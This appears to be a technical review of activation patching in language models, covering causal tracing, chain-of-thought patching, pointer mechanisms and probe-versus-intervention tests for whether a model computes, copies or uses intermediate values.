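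A patch can have no effect even when the inserted activations contain the relevant information. In one test, a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The recipient prompt can thus override information that the same kind of intervention transfers when the prompt is different.

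### The late site in causal tracing

The best-known example of a site close to the answer comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise. This procedure, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising.

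Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Two sites stood out, an early one at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and a late one at the last token of the prompt in the last layers. Restoring a single state at the early site recovered up to 8.7 points on average, less than half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues' discovery was the early site. They called the late site unsurprising and noted that restoring the final vector there naturally restores the whole prediction.

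Most of the effect at the early site came from MLPs, while attention mattered more at the late site. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention then copies this information to the last token.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined how the answer reaches the late site. The study converted what each attention and MLP block added at the last token into scores for words. In 68.2 per cent of 1,209 queries to GPT-2 XL, the word that the model eventually predicted scored highest in at least one attention block's output. For MLP blocks, the figure was 31.3 per cent. Before the attention blocks raised its score, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words scored from the subject's state. This suggests that the heads were selecting one attribute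 from many rather than just forwarding a finished answer. However, these scores only approximate what a state contains, especially in the early layers.

Later studies have interpreted strong effects at the last token differently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the late site in all four models it tested, including two that don't generate text from left to right. It calls this site expected, because the model's prediction comes from there, and concentrates on the early site. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) used large effects at the last token to argue that models work out the relation in a question, such as "is located in", mainly at that position, from the early to the middle-late layers. The model may well do so, but information that arrives there from elsewhere would also produce large effects, as would the finished answer in the late layers.

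Models differ more at the early site. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs had strong effects at the subject's last token in the GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in the Qwen-based models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found an attention effect in Qwen, but it was secondary to the effect of the MLPs.

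Even a state that carries information about the answer doesn't necessarily show where to edit a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, edited 652 facts in GPT-J and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the edited layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing reveals which states carry information about the answer. Their result concerns whether those states indicate which weights to edit.

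### Reasoning states in runs that ask only for the answer

It is harder to tell what a patch transferred when the model can write many words after it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They used 1,319 school-level word problems and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The donor prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the recipient prompt gave the same problem but asked only for the final number. The researchers copied the residual stream of a single reasoning token to the last token of the recipient prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue writing.

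Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7 per cent of the problems correctly when asked only for the number, and 84.6 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. For 99.5 per cent of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. Qwen's figures were 19.8, 89.2 and 99.7 per cent. Patching also led to right answers on problems that the models had got wrong in their own reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

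The patched state could have held the answer or a method for solving this particular problem. It could also have just switched the model into step-by-step reasoning. The recipient prompt still contains the whole problem, so a model that starts writing out steps can solve it from the text.

Answer transfer explains few of the successes. Llama was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it responded to a patch with full reasoning, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when it responded with just a number, which is not much more often than without a patch. States from verbs led Llama to the right answer 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for states from the results of arithmetic steps. In Qwen, the figures were 47.4 and 11.9 per cent. Success was highest for states from the first quarter of the reasoning and lowest for states from the last. If the patches mainly carried finished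 answers, states near the results and towards the end of the reasoning should have done best.

Some late states probably did transfer the answer. Among patches that led to a bare number, those from the last quarter succeeded somewhat more often, at 15.3 per cent. Numbers outside calculations also did well in Llama, which Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute to how often those numbers appear in the final answer.

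A switch into reasoning would explain why patching from verbs succeeds. A verb usually comes mid-sentence, and a model that continues the sentence is already explaining its solution. Several published examples fit this. After a patch from the verb "find", Llama began with "find the number of pears" and then worked through the problem. A state from the result of a calculation is more likely to lead to a short numerical output, which also fits the recipient prompt's instruction.

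Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer by replacing the copied states with random vectors of the same length. They did this for about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems, and 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. So the content of the state mattered in most cases. But that content could have been just a switch into step-by-step reasoning, which a random vector is unlikely to contain, so the control can't show that the state contained anything specific to the problem. The researchers also tried random vectors only where the original patch had worked, so 20.7 per cent is not the success rate of random vectors in general.

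The figure of over 99 per cent also depends on the number of attempts. A 150-token chain of thought patched at 16 layers gives 2,400 chances to find the right answer. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2 per cent would be enough to solve 99 per cent of problems at least once. Attempts at neighbouring tokens and layers are not independent, so the required rate is higher, but a high figure is still easy to reach. The success rate per patch is more informative, and ranged from 18.2 to 32.7 per cent across Llama's layers.

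The result doesn't depend entirely on search. Mehrafarin and colleagues also looked for a single combination of layer and relative token position that worked across many problems. When the model had enough room to write, the best combination in the first quarter of the reasoning solved 71 or 80 per cent of them, depending on the length allowed. They chose it on the same problems, which somewhat favours its score. No combination from the other quarters solved more than 24 per cent. A state from so early in the reasoning is unlikely to contain the answer, and 80 per cent is close to what Llama achieves when the prompt simply asks it to reason. This is what we would expect if the state acted as a switch, although it could also contain a plan for the particular problem.

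Donors from other problems would help decide between these explanations, but in this study the donor and recipient always share the same problem. Suppose instead that the recipient problem has 3 red and 2 blue boxes with 4 pens in each, so the answer is (3 + 2) · 4 = 20. In the donor problem, someone gives away 3 of 9 boxes, and each remaining box has 5 pens, so the answer is (9 − 3) · 5 = 30.

| What the state transfers | Expected answer |
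|---|---|
| The donor's answer | 30 |
| The donor's method, subtracting before multiplying | (3 − 2) · 4 = 4 |
| A switch into step-by-step reasoning | 20 |

If donors from other problems led to the recipient's correct answer as often as donors from the same problem, the switch would be enough to explain the result. If they worked much less often, the original states must have carried something specific to the problem. A donor with the same wording but different numbers could then help show whether that was a method or an answer.

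Other studies have used such controls. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which examines prompts that override a word's usual meaning, found recovery scores near or above 1 with donors from the same item and negative scores on average with donors from different items, so the states carried item-specific information. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used donors that follow the same rule as the recipient but contain different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that doesn't depend on those tokens. The chain-of-thought experiment would also need the same number of attempts for each type of donor, with the layers and token positions chosen on a separate set of problems.

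## Telling a pointer or an intermediate value from the answer

A patch that transfers an earlier step instead of the answer can produce an output that is neither prompt's answer, like the 28 in the arithmetic example. Patching from a donor prompt with the same answer can show that a state holds something other than the answer. To find out what it holds, researchers write down the algorithm they suspect the model uses and choose prompts for which each thing the state might hold would lead to a different output.

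### Making the swap on paper first

This design is based on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know all the low-level facts about a neural network, but a list of weights and activations doesn't explain the principles behind its behaviour. An algorithm can explain them, provided it responds to interventions the same way the network does. A researcher can test this for (a + b) · c in three steps.

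1. Write the algorithm as a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the rules are s = a + b and y = s · c.
2. Match a variable with a site in the network, for example s with the last token's residual stream at layer 15.
3. Make the same swap in both. On paper, replace the recipient's s, which is 5, with the donor's 7, so that y becomes 7 · 4 = 28. In the network, patch the matching site.

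This swap is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs for which the network's output matches the predicted one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the same standard, counting a variable as a good summary of a component if intervening on either has the same effect.

In mediation analysis, an output that differs from both unpatched runs means that the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect are both nonzero, so the site and its bypass both affect the output. An output of 27 would also meet this condition, but the causal model more specifically predicts exactly 28.

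Even an output that matches a prediction may be ambiguous if the prompts are badly chosen. Suppose the recipient is still (2 + 3) · 4, with the answer 20, and the donor is (1 + 9) · 8, with the answer 80. Transferring the donor's sum gives 10 · 4 = 40, but transferring its multiplier also gives 5 · 8 = 40. An output of 40 rules out answer transfer, but it doesn't show whether the state held the sum or the multiplier. The predictions therefore have to differ from each other as well as from the two original answers.

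He and Wu applied this rule to their message-passing networks before looking at any outputs. In one of their cases, ignoring the donor's message leads to "room", forwarding the donor's answer leads to "kitchen", and looking up the name in the message leads to "hospital". They first checked the test on four small networks they had designed so that either the sender or the receiver had to work out the answer. The test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

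### A pointer to a drink

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) used this design to study how language models track what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Carla believes her container holds, and the right answer is coffee. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

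Ordinary patching showed when information about the characters, containers and drinks reached the last token, but not what that information was. Prakash and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm. As the model reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second. Each drink's token also stores the marks of its character and container. To answer the question, the model uses the marks of Carla and her container to find the mark of the matching drink, which is "second". It then uses this mark to fetch the drink.

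They call each of these steps a *lookback*. One token holds a pointer, an earlier token holds a matching address, and attention brings over the information stored next to the address. This is useful because the model processes the story before the question, when its input doesn't yet show which facts it will need.

To test the last step, they wrote a donor story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, and Bob comes second with another new drink. The question is the same, so the donor's answer is tea. They copied the state of the last token, a colon, from the donor run into the recipient run.

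| What the later layers use from the copied state | What the patched run does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the names in the question | Looks up Carla's drink in the recipient's story | coffee |
| A pointer to the first drink | Fetches the first drink in the recipient's story | beer |
| The donor's answer | Reads it out | tea |

When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the output changed from coffee to beer. When they patched a layer after 56, the output changed to tea in all 80 cases. They conclude that the model fetches the drink between layers 52 and 56.

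The donor's story doesn't mention beer, so the copied state can't have contained it. The word must have come from the recipient's story through the bypass, with the donor's state acting as a pointer that determined only which drink the model fetched. When the output is tea, the copied state must have supplied the answer itself, because the recipient's story contains no tea for a pointer to fetch.

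The recipient's story has only two drinks, so a patch that merely disrupted the search for coffee could also make the model choose beer. But such damage should produce a mixture of outputs, and the model switched to beer consistently across the stories. The result also leaves some doubt about what the pointer consisted of. The model would also output beer if the state still held the marks of the first character and the first container, which the model uses to find the drink's mark. The same difficulty arises in telling a sum from copies of the numbers to be added.

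Another experiment changed the addresses instead of the pointer. Both stories contained the same facts in the opposite order, so the answer was coffee in both. Prakash and colleagues gave each drink's token the state that the same drink had in the other story, which changed its address but not the word. The output became beer, most reliably when they patched layers 33 to 38. Answer transfer can't explain this result, because it would have left the output as coffee.

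### When the pointer leads to the donor's answer

A mark for first or second works well in a story with two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists, in which each group links a person to something they love. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find what a person loves:

- *Positional* retrieval uses the position of the group in the list.
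- *Lexical* retrieval uses the name in the question.
- *Reflexive* retrieval uses a pointer to the target word itself.

A model can need a pointer to the word it is looking for because attention can only read from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't store anything about it, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name stored together with tea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that an earlier step finds a pointer to "Tim", which the last token then uses to fetch the name.

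The prompts are designed so that the three mechanisms predict different outputs. In one example, the question is what Tim loves in the recipient prompt and what Ann loves in the donor prompt.

| Position | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The recipient's answer is tea and the donor's is pie. If the last token's state carries the position of Ann's group in the donor, the patched model should answer jam, the second item in the recipient's list. If the state carries the name Ann, the model should answer ale. If the state carries a pointer to the word "pie", the model should find that word in the recipient's list and answer pie.

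Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on lists of 20 groups. In Gemma-2-2B, the positional prediction was right when the donor's position was near the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of outputs when the position was in the middle. There the model relied more on lexical retrieval when the question asked for the last item of a group, and more on reflexive retrieval when it asked for the first.

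The evidence for reflexive retrieval was ambiguous. Reflexive retrieval predicts that the model will give the donor's answer, "pie", but a state that simply held "pie" would also produce that answer. To distinguish the two explanations, they changed the donor so that its answer no longer appeared anywhere in the recipient's text. For example, Ann now loves cod in the donor prompt, while the recipient's list still contains only ale, jam, pie and tea.

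| What the copied state holds | Donor's answer is in the recipient's text | Donor's answer is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the word | pie | Not cod, because there is nothing to fetch |
| The answer | pie | cod |

They patched Gemma-2-2B at the last layer before retrieval and again one layer later. Both patches could produce the donor's answer with the original donors, but only the later patch produced the absent word with the new donors. This indicates that the state held a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer at the next.

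The state might instead have already held "cod" at the earlier layer, with the model suppressing words that don't appear in its text. The later patch is evidence against this, because the model did output the absent word when the patched state contained it. The comparison can't rule out a filter that operates only in the layer between the two patches. But the model also fetches the answer in that layer, so a pointer is the simpler explanation.

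Pointers can also be tested more directly. An attention head determines where to read by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with *key* vectors at earlier ones, so a pointer should act by changing the query. He and Wu tested this in one of their message-passing models. When they inserted a donor's message but restored the receiver's queries to their original values, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Inserting only the changed queries reproduced the effect of the donor's message, again in 2,047 cases.

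They also tried a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary pretrained transformer, which generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Copying the name's state from a donor raised the number of predicted third answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Changing only where the model attended when it read the table accounted for the effect in 70 of 72 changed cases, compared with 2 of 72 for random attention patterns. The transfer was far from complete, but where it worked, the copied state behaved as a pointer would.

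### Rules, entities and relations

Other studies have applied the same reasoning to abstract rules. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses prompts that contain arbitrary words in one of two patterns. The third word repeats the first in ABA and the second in ABB, and the model has to complete the last example. The study copied the outputs of a group of attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

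After the patch, Llama-3.1-8B completed 83 per cent of ABA patterns correctly, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. For ABB, the figures were 83 per cent with shared words and 81 per cent without. The heads must therefore have transferred something more abstract than the words. In two other models, the heads probably carried some information about particular words too, because on ABA, donors without shared words had only about two-thirds of the effect of matched donors in Gemma-2-2B and about half in Qwen3-4B.

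The predicted output in this test is the recipient's own correct answer, which a general improvement at the task could also produce. A further test used recipient prompts that contained only the words A and B, with no examples to show which rule applied. Gemma-2-2B completed them with A in 56 per cent of cases after patches from ABA donors, and with B in 73 per cent after patches from ABB donors. Without a patch, the figures were 1 and 8 per cent. The donors contained the recipient's two words, and the patch included heads that retrieve the answer, so it may have transferred the answer directly. But patching only those heads gave 18 per cent on ABA, so answer transfer can explain only part of the effect.

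*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) swapped both the entities and the operations in a calculation. It studied *looped transformers*, which apply the same few layers repeatedly, so they can take more steps on longer problems. The small models learned to start from an entity in an artificial knowledge graph and follow a list of relations, much as one might go from a person to their birthplace and then to the country it is in.

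In one type of model, the last token seemed to hold the entity the model had reached, while the relation tokens determined which relation came next. Liang and colleagues replaced the last token's state in one problem (the recipient) with its state at the same loop in another (the donor). If this causal account is right, the recipient's next relation should then apply to the donor's entity. For example, if the donor had reached Marie Curie and the recipient's next relation were "born in", the result would be Warsaw. This prediction held in 100 per cent of cases at the fifth step, 93.8 per cent at the eleventh and 95.2 per cent at the fourteenth, although the training problems had at most eleven steps. The recipient's own next entity never appeared in these cases.

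To change which relation the model used, they replaced a relation token's state with the same token's state from a different loop of the same run. At the loop where the model would normally use the sixth relation, restoring the fifth relation's earlier state made the model use the fifth again. Giving the sixth relation's token its state from a later loop made the model skip to the seventh. Both changes had the predicted effect in all 58 cases.

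One of the later states came from a loop where the model was using the tenth relation. If the state had contained a pointer to the current relation, the patched model should have jumped to the tenth. It still moved only to the seventh, so the state seems to have marked the sixth relation as already used. Liang and colleagues note that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once, so they isolated a direction in the activations that distinguishes unused from used relations. Adding this direction to the later state of the sixth relation raised the accuracy of the normal step from 9.4 to 100 per cent.

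In another type of looped model, the donors had a different starting entity but the same relations, so the predicted output was the donor's own answer. The patched model gave that answer 73.4 per cent of the time. Answer transfer can't explain this match, as it normally might, because the patch was made at the position of the fifth relation. That position can't receive information from later ones, and the answer depended on nine more relations, so the copied state can't have contained the answer.

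### When the predicted output never appears

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) investigated why models that process images and text often report a spatial fact correctly but fail to use it in a later step. One text-only experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B carries an intermediate value from one operation to the next.

In one example, both prompts start with the number 10. The recipient prompt sets it to 2 and then adds 3, which gives 5. The donor prompt adds 2 and then subtracts 1, which gives 12 and then 11. If a patch transfers the donor's intermediate value, the model should add the recipient's 3 to the donor's 12 and answer 15.

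Patching 16 pairs of prompts at eight layers and three token positions made 384 patches, and none gave the predicted output. Thirteen patches changed the answer, and together the patches slightly lowered the average probability of the recipient's correct answer, but they didn't measurably raise the probability of the predicted output.

This result is weaker evidence than 384 independent tests would provide, because the patches reuse the same 16 pairs. At any one site, no successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21 per cent. With 384 independent tests of the same thing, the limit would be about 1 per cent. Also, 48 of the patches could not have changed the answer, because they replaced outputs of the model's last layer at tokens before the end of the prompt, and no later layer uses those states.

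Each of the remaining patches also replaced the state of only one token, so later tokens could still read the recipient's original numbers and operations from the rest of the prompt. The model may have stored the intermediate value across several tokens, calculated it only at the end, or combined the operations without ever representing it.

Prakash and colleagues got a null result from patching even though the information was present. In some of their stories, a sentence states whether one character can see the other. Patching either this sentence or the question and answer tokens alone had no effect between layers 24 and 31, but patching both together had an effect. They explain that changing only the pointer or only its address creates a mismatch, so the model can't connect the two.

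A null result is more informative when a similar patch is known to work. In the test with the absent word "cod", the patch one layer later was that comparison. For Zhang and Lu's experiment, a suitable comparison would be a patch at the last token in a late layer, which should transfer the donor's answer of 11. When they copied states back into the same run, the answer stayed the same in all 128 cases. This shows that the procedure did no damage, but not that it could transfer a value. Zhang and Lu therefore limit their negative conclusion to the transfer of an intermediate value through a single token.

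### Does a third answer confirm the causal model?

A third answer may show only that the causal model fits the pairs tested, as the history of positional retrieval suggests. Earlier studies, including the one by Prakash and colleagues, found good evidence for positional retrieval in prompts with two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then measured how well it predicted the output probabilities of Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, a purely positional model scored 0.44 on average, worse than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. A model that combined the three mechanisms scored 0.95. Its dozens of fitted weights give it an advantage, but the researchers set aside part of the data for testing.

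The balance between the mechanisms also depends on the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. A causal model that fits short lists may therefore need different weights or mechanisms for longer prompts.

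The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a state was not just transferring the answer. When Llama-3-70B answers beer after a patch from a story about tea, answer transfer cannot explain that output, even if the proposed algorithm is wrong in other respects. Likewise, all three mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms* use information for finding the answer, so if a mixture of them replaces a single mechanism in the explanation, the patched state is still a pointer rather than the answer.

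A claim about the algorithm has to hold on prompts where rival algorithms predict different results. For the skipped relation in the looped transformer, for example, a pointer and a "used" mark both predicted a change, but they predicted different next relations. Some rivals may make the same predictions on every pair that a researcher tries, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports that patching one site at a time often constrains the possible interactions between sites much less than patching them jointly.

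## Whether a value was computed, copied or passed on

Even if a patch shows that a site held the sum of two numbers, the model may have added them somewhere else and moved the result there. A value can have four separate properties at a site:

- The value is *present* if the state there carries information about it.
- It is *readable* if a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can predict it on new prompts.
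- The site *computed* it if the component there produced it from other values instead of receiving it ready-made.
- The model *uses* it if later layers rely on it to produce the output.

Each property can hold without the next. A digit from the question can be present at the last token even though a probe can't read it there. Even if a probe can read it, the site didn't compute it, because attention copied it from the question. And a component may compute a value that nothing later uses. For example, a network that always adds the first two numbers in a prompt would compute a + b even if the question were only about c.

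A model can also use a value that researchers fail to read. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) decoded the states of Gemma-3-4B-it with a *lens*, which converts an intermediate state into scores for words. In antonym and translation prompts, one lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token in layer 4. But when the researchers replaced that token's state with the state for another word, the model gave the new word's antonym or translation in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures: linear probes can miss information in a nonlinear form.

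### Changing the recipient's operation

In the (a + b) · c example, an output of 28 doesn't show whether the site held the donor's sum or copies of its a and b. A recipient prompt with a different operation can distinguish these cases. For example, the donor can still be (1 + 6) · 3 while the recipient is (b − a) · c with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so the recipient's own answer is (3 − 2) · 4 = 4.

| What the later layers use from the site | What the patched run amounts to | Output |
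|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3 − 2) · 4 | 4 |
| The donor's sum | 7 · 4 | 28 |
| Copies of the donor's a and b | (6 − 1) · 4 | 20 |
| Copies of all three donor inputs | (6 − 1) · 3 | 15 |
| The donor's answer | 21, read out directly | 21 |

If the site holds the finished sum, the recipient's minus sign comes too late to affect it, but if the site holds the two numbers, the later layers subtract them. A site that holds both the sum and c would still give 7 · 3 = 21, the same result as a site that holds the answer. The recipient could distinguish these two cases by also adding c instead of multiplying by it, since the sum and c would then give 7 + 3 = 10, while the answer would still give 21.

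The table is based on the assumption that the later layers read the operation from outside the patched site. If the site carried the donor's plus sign along with its a and b, the patched run would compute (1 + 6) · 4 = 28, the same output as if the site carried the sum. No choice of numbers can separate these two cases, because the two numbers and the plus sign determine the sum. An output of 20 is therefore good evidence for copies, but 28 is good evidence for a sum only if the researcher has other grounds to think the site didn't carry the operation.

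### Testing for copies and mixtures

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) develops a series of tests for these distinctions and checks them on cases with known answers. The tests start with copies. Merin made sets of ten prompts from 77 school-level word problems. The prompts in each set differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their ten states at the last token must come from that digit.

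Subtracting each set's average state removes everything the ten prompts share. A probe trained on what remained could identify the digit on new kinds of problem 79 to 88 per cent of the time on average in three models, and 92 to 97 per cent of the time in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right only 12 to 27 per cent of the time. Its best result with about 45,000 training questions was 52 per cent. The digit was present, but its effect on the state was small compared with the differences between questions.

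In Ouro-1.4B, the same method almost perfectly identified a number and a colour word from an irrelevant sentence about park benches. If the last token carries traces of everything in the prompt, a probe that seems to read a + b there may just be combining traces of a and b.

Merin therefore varies the operands together and compares the probe with a baseline, a linear probe that receives the two digits directly. If the state held only a code for a plus a code for b, a linear probe on the state could predict the sum no better than the baseline. A higher score shows that the network has combined the operands in some way, but the result could be an arbitrary mixture from which a probe might predict a − b as easily as a + b.

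The next test, the *operation swap*, uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether they add or subtract. Merin removes the part of the states that copies can explain, then measures how much of the remaining variance each candidate value explains.

D₊ = share for a + b − share for a − b, on addition problems

D₋ = share for a − b − share for a + b, on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the states always favoured differences, D₊ would fall by as much as D₋ rose, so the preference would cancel out of I. Passing requires D₊ and D₋ to be positive, and I to be reliably above zero and at least 30 per cent of N, the average share for the value that the problems require. Merin chose the 30 per cent threshold by running the test on 420 synthetic data sets that contained copies and arbitrary mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio of I to N among them was 19 per cent.

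The first version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed in a case where the right result was clear. Qwen2.5-7B was one token away from writing the intermediate value b, but the measure I was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05. The swap failed because each pair of operands had its own code, from which a linear probe can learn any function of the pair. Four random functions scored 99 to 100 per cent, so the correct operation could not score noticeably higher.

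Merin then fixed the version based on variance and tried it on new data. It gave the right result in Qwen2.5-7B, where I was 65 per cent of N, and in Mistral-7B, where it was 48 per cent. None of 420 new synthetic data sets passed. But in small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, the swap gave positive results at every position tested, including positions where the model didn't use the value. Passing is therefore evidence that a value is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it or where the model computed it.

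To test whether the model uses a value, Merin replaces only part of a state. The researcher finds the directions in which the state varies with the candidate value, then gives the recipient's state the donor's value along those directions. Merin calls this a *clamp*, although it inserts the value from another prompt instead of holding the site at one constant. The directions for a computed value may overlap with those for a copied digit, so the clamp first removes the overlap. In one experiment, this reduced the share of pairs in which the model wrote the donor's intermediate value from 30 to 2 per cent, which means that most of the apparent effect of the computed value had come from the copied digit.

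The clamp worked where the value was certainly in use. Applying it one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b made the model write the donor's b in 61 per cent of pairs. Applying it to the written digit changed a calculation four tokens later in 81 per cent of pairs. Random directions had no effect in either case. Merin points out that both results are almost guaranteed, since the value is either the next token or the token itself, so the clamp also needed a test on a value that the model never writes.

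### A country the model can name but doesn't use

For that test, Merin prompted Qwen2.5-7B to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model must work out the country but never writes it. Merin first replaced whole states with those from prompts about cities in other countries, and separately measured how well a simple classifier could identify the country from the model's states.

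| Site | Country readable | Answer changes to the donor's capital |
|---|---|---|
| City's last token, layers 8 to 12 | 94–96% | 82–84% |
| City's last token, layer 24 | 94–96% | 0% |
| Prompt's last token, layers 12 to 20 | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| Prompt's last token, layer 24 | 92–100% | 100% |

The country is about equally readable at all four sites, but the effects of patching differ greatly. In the middle layers, the model uses the state at the city's token. By layer 24 it no longer does, although the country is still readable there. At the prompt's last token, the country is readable from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire state has almost no effect up to layer 20. By layer 24 the model has determined the capital, so the patch transfers the answer.

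The clamp gave the same result with 1,038 cities that the model knew. Replacing only the country's directions at the city's token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs, close to the 85 per cent from replacing the whole state. Replacing random directions, or directions that carried only the city's name, never did. When the other city was in the same country, the clamp changed the answer no more often than random directions did. The clamp had no effect at the prompt's last token.

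The null result at the last token is convincing because the whole-state patch had no effect there either. If the country had been present in a form that the clamp missed, the whole-state patch would still have included it. The success at the city's token shows that the clamp can detect a strong signal, but not that it can detect a faint one, because removing the overlap with the city's name left 99 per cent of the country's directions intact.

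Zahedi and colleagues found the same separation in Gemma-3-4B-it. For questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the state or country was readable at the city's token as early as layer 7, and swapping it there could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. It was also readable at the position where the model gives its answer, but the model didn't use it there.

A model can fail to use information that would have improved its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value in 73.9 per cent of the trials that the model answered wrongly.

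### A faint sum in Ouro-1.4B

Merin's main application was Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops work as hidden reasoning steps. In a typical problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer, a + b − c, is 47, and the model never writes the intermediate value, 60. Merin examined the model's state just after the tens digit, 4, when the model is about to produce the 7.

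The last digit of a + b was readable there about 21 percentage points better than copies could explain. In the operation swap, a + b explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variance on addition problems and a − b explained 0.4 per cent. On subtraction problems, where the first step is a − b, the figures were 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. D₊ is therefore 0.2, D₋ is 0.7 and I is 0.45, which is about 64 per cent of N (63 per cent without rounding). The state passes the test, and it also passed when Merin removed the part that the carry and borrow could explain, although the lead of a + b over a − b on addition problems then fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points.

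Even so, the result doesn't establish that Ouro computed a + b on the way to the answer. The last digit of a + b always matches the last digit of the answer plus c. In the example, the answer ends in 7 and c ends in 3, so their sum ends in 0, as 60 does. No probe could distinguish a model that computed a + b first from one that found the answer another way and then combined it with a copy of c.

It is also unclear whether Ouro uses the value. Clamping the answer's directions at the end of the first three loops changed the written digit to the donor's in 91 per cent of pairs. Clamping the directions for a + b did so in about 4 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions. Merin ran this test before adding the step that removes copies, so even the 4 per cent may partly reflect copied digits.

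Merin found no clear sign that Ouro keeps a running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, which would be a natural place for one. Replacing the whole state at every token at the end of that sentence changed the answer in 0.1 per cent of pairs, while replacing b's own token changed it in 91 per cent. The model seems to go back to the number in the question.

### Whether a model passes a sub-answer on

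Merin also re-examined a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that language models compute sub-answers only while writing out their reasoning. The problems have the form "a = k + b, b = d₁ + d₂". In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to give the value of a without writing out its reasoning. A probe could read b at the last token of the prompt up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common value. This might suggest that the model computes b early and passes it on to the answer.

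To test this, Merin used pairs with the same answer but different values of b. For example, the recipient could have k = 2 and b = 3 + 1, and the donor k = 1 and b = 4 + 1, so both answers are 6. Merin replaced the recipient's states with the donor's at all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer, after every layer. If the model passes b on through these tokens, the patched run should give 2 + 5 = 7. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the token of the number that differed, here the 3 with the 4, produced it in 88 to 90 per cent.

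The model therefore doesn't carry b past its equation as a separate value. It might still carry the finished answer, but this design can't detect that because both prompts have the same answer. Merin repeated the test with pairs that had the same k but different answers, and the patch then produced the donor's answer in about 8 per cent of cases. Most of this effect came from the "=" just before the answer. The model may carry a weak trace of the answer there, or copies of the inputs together with k.

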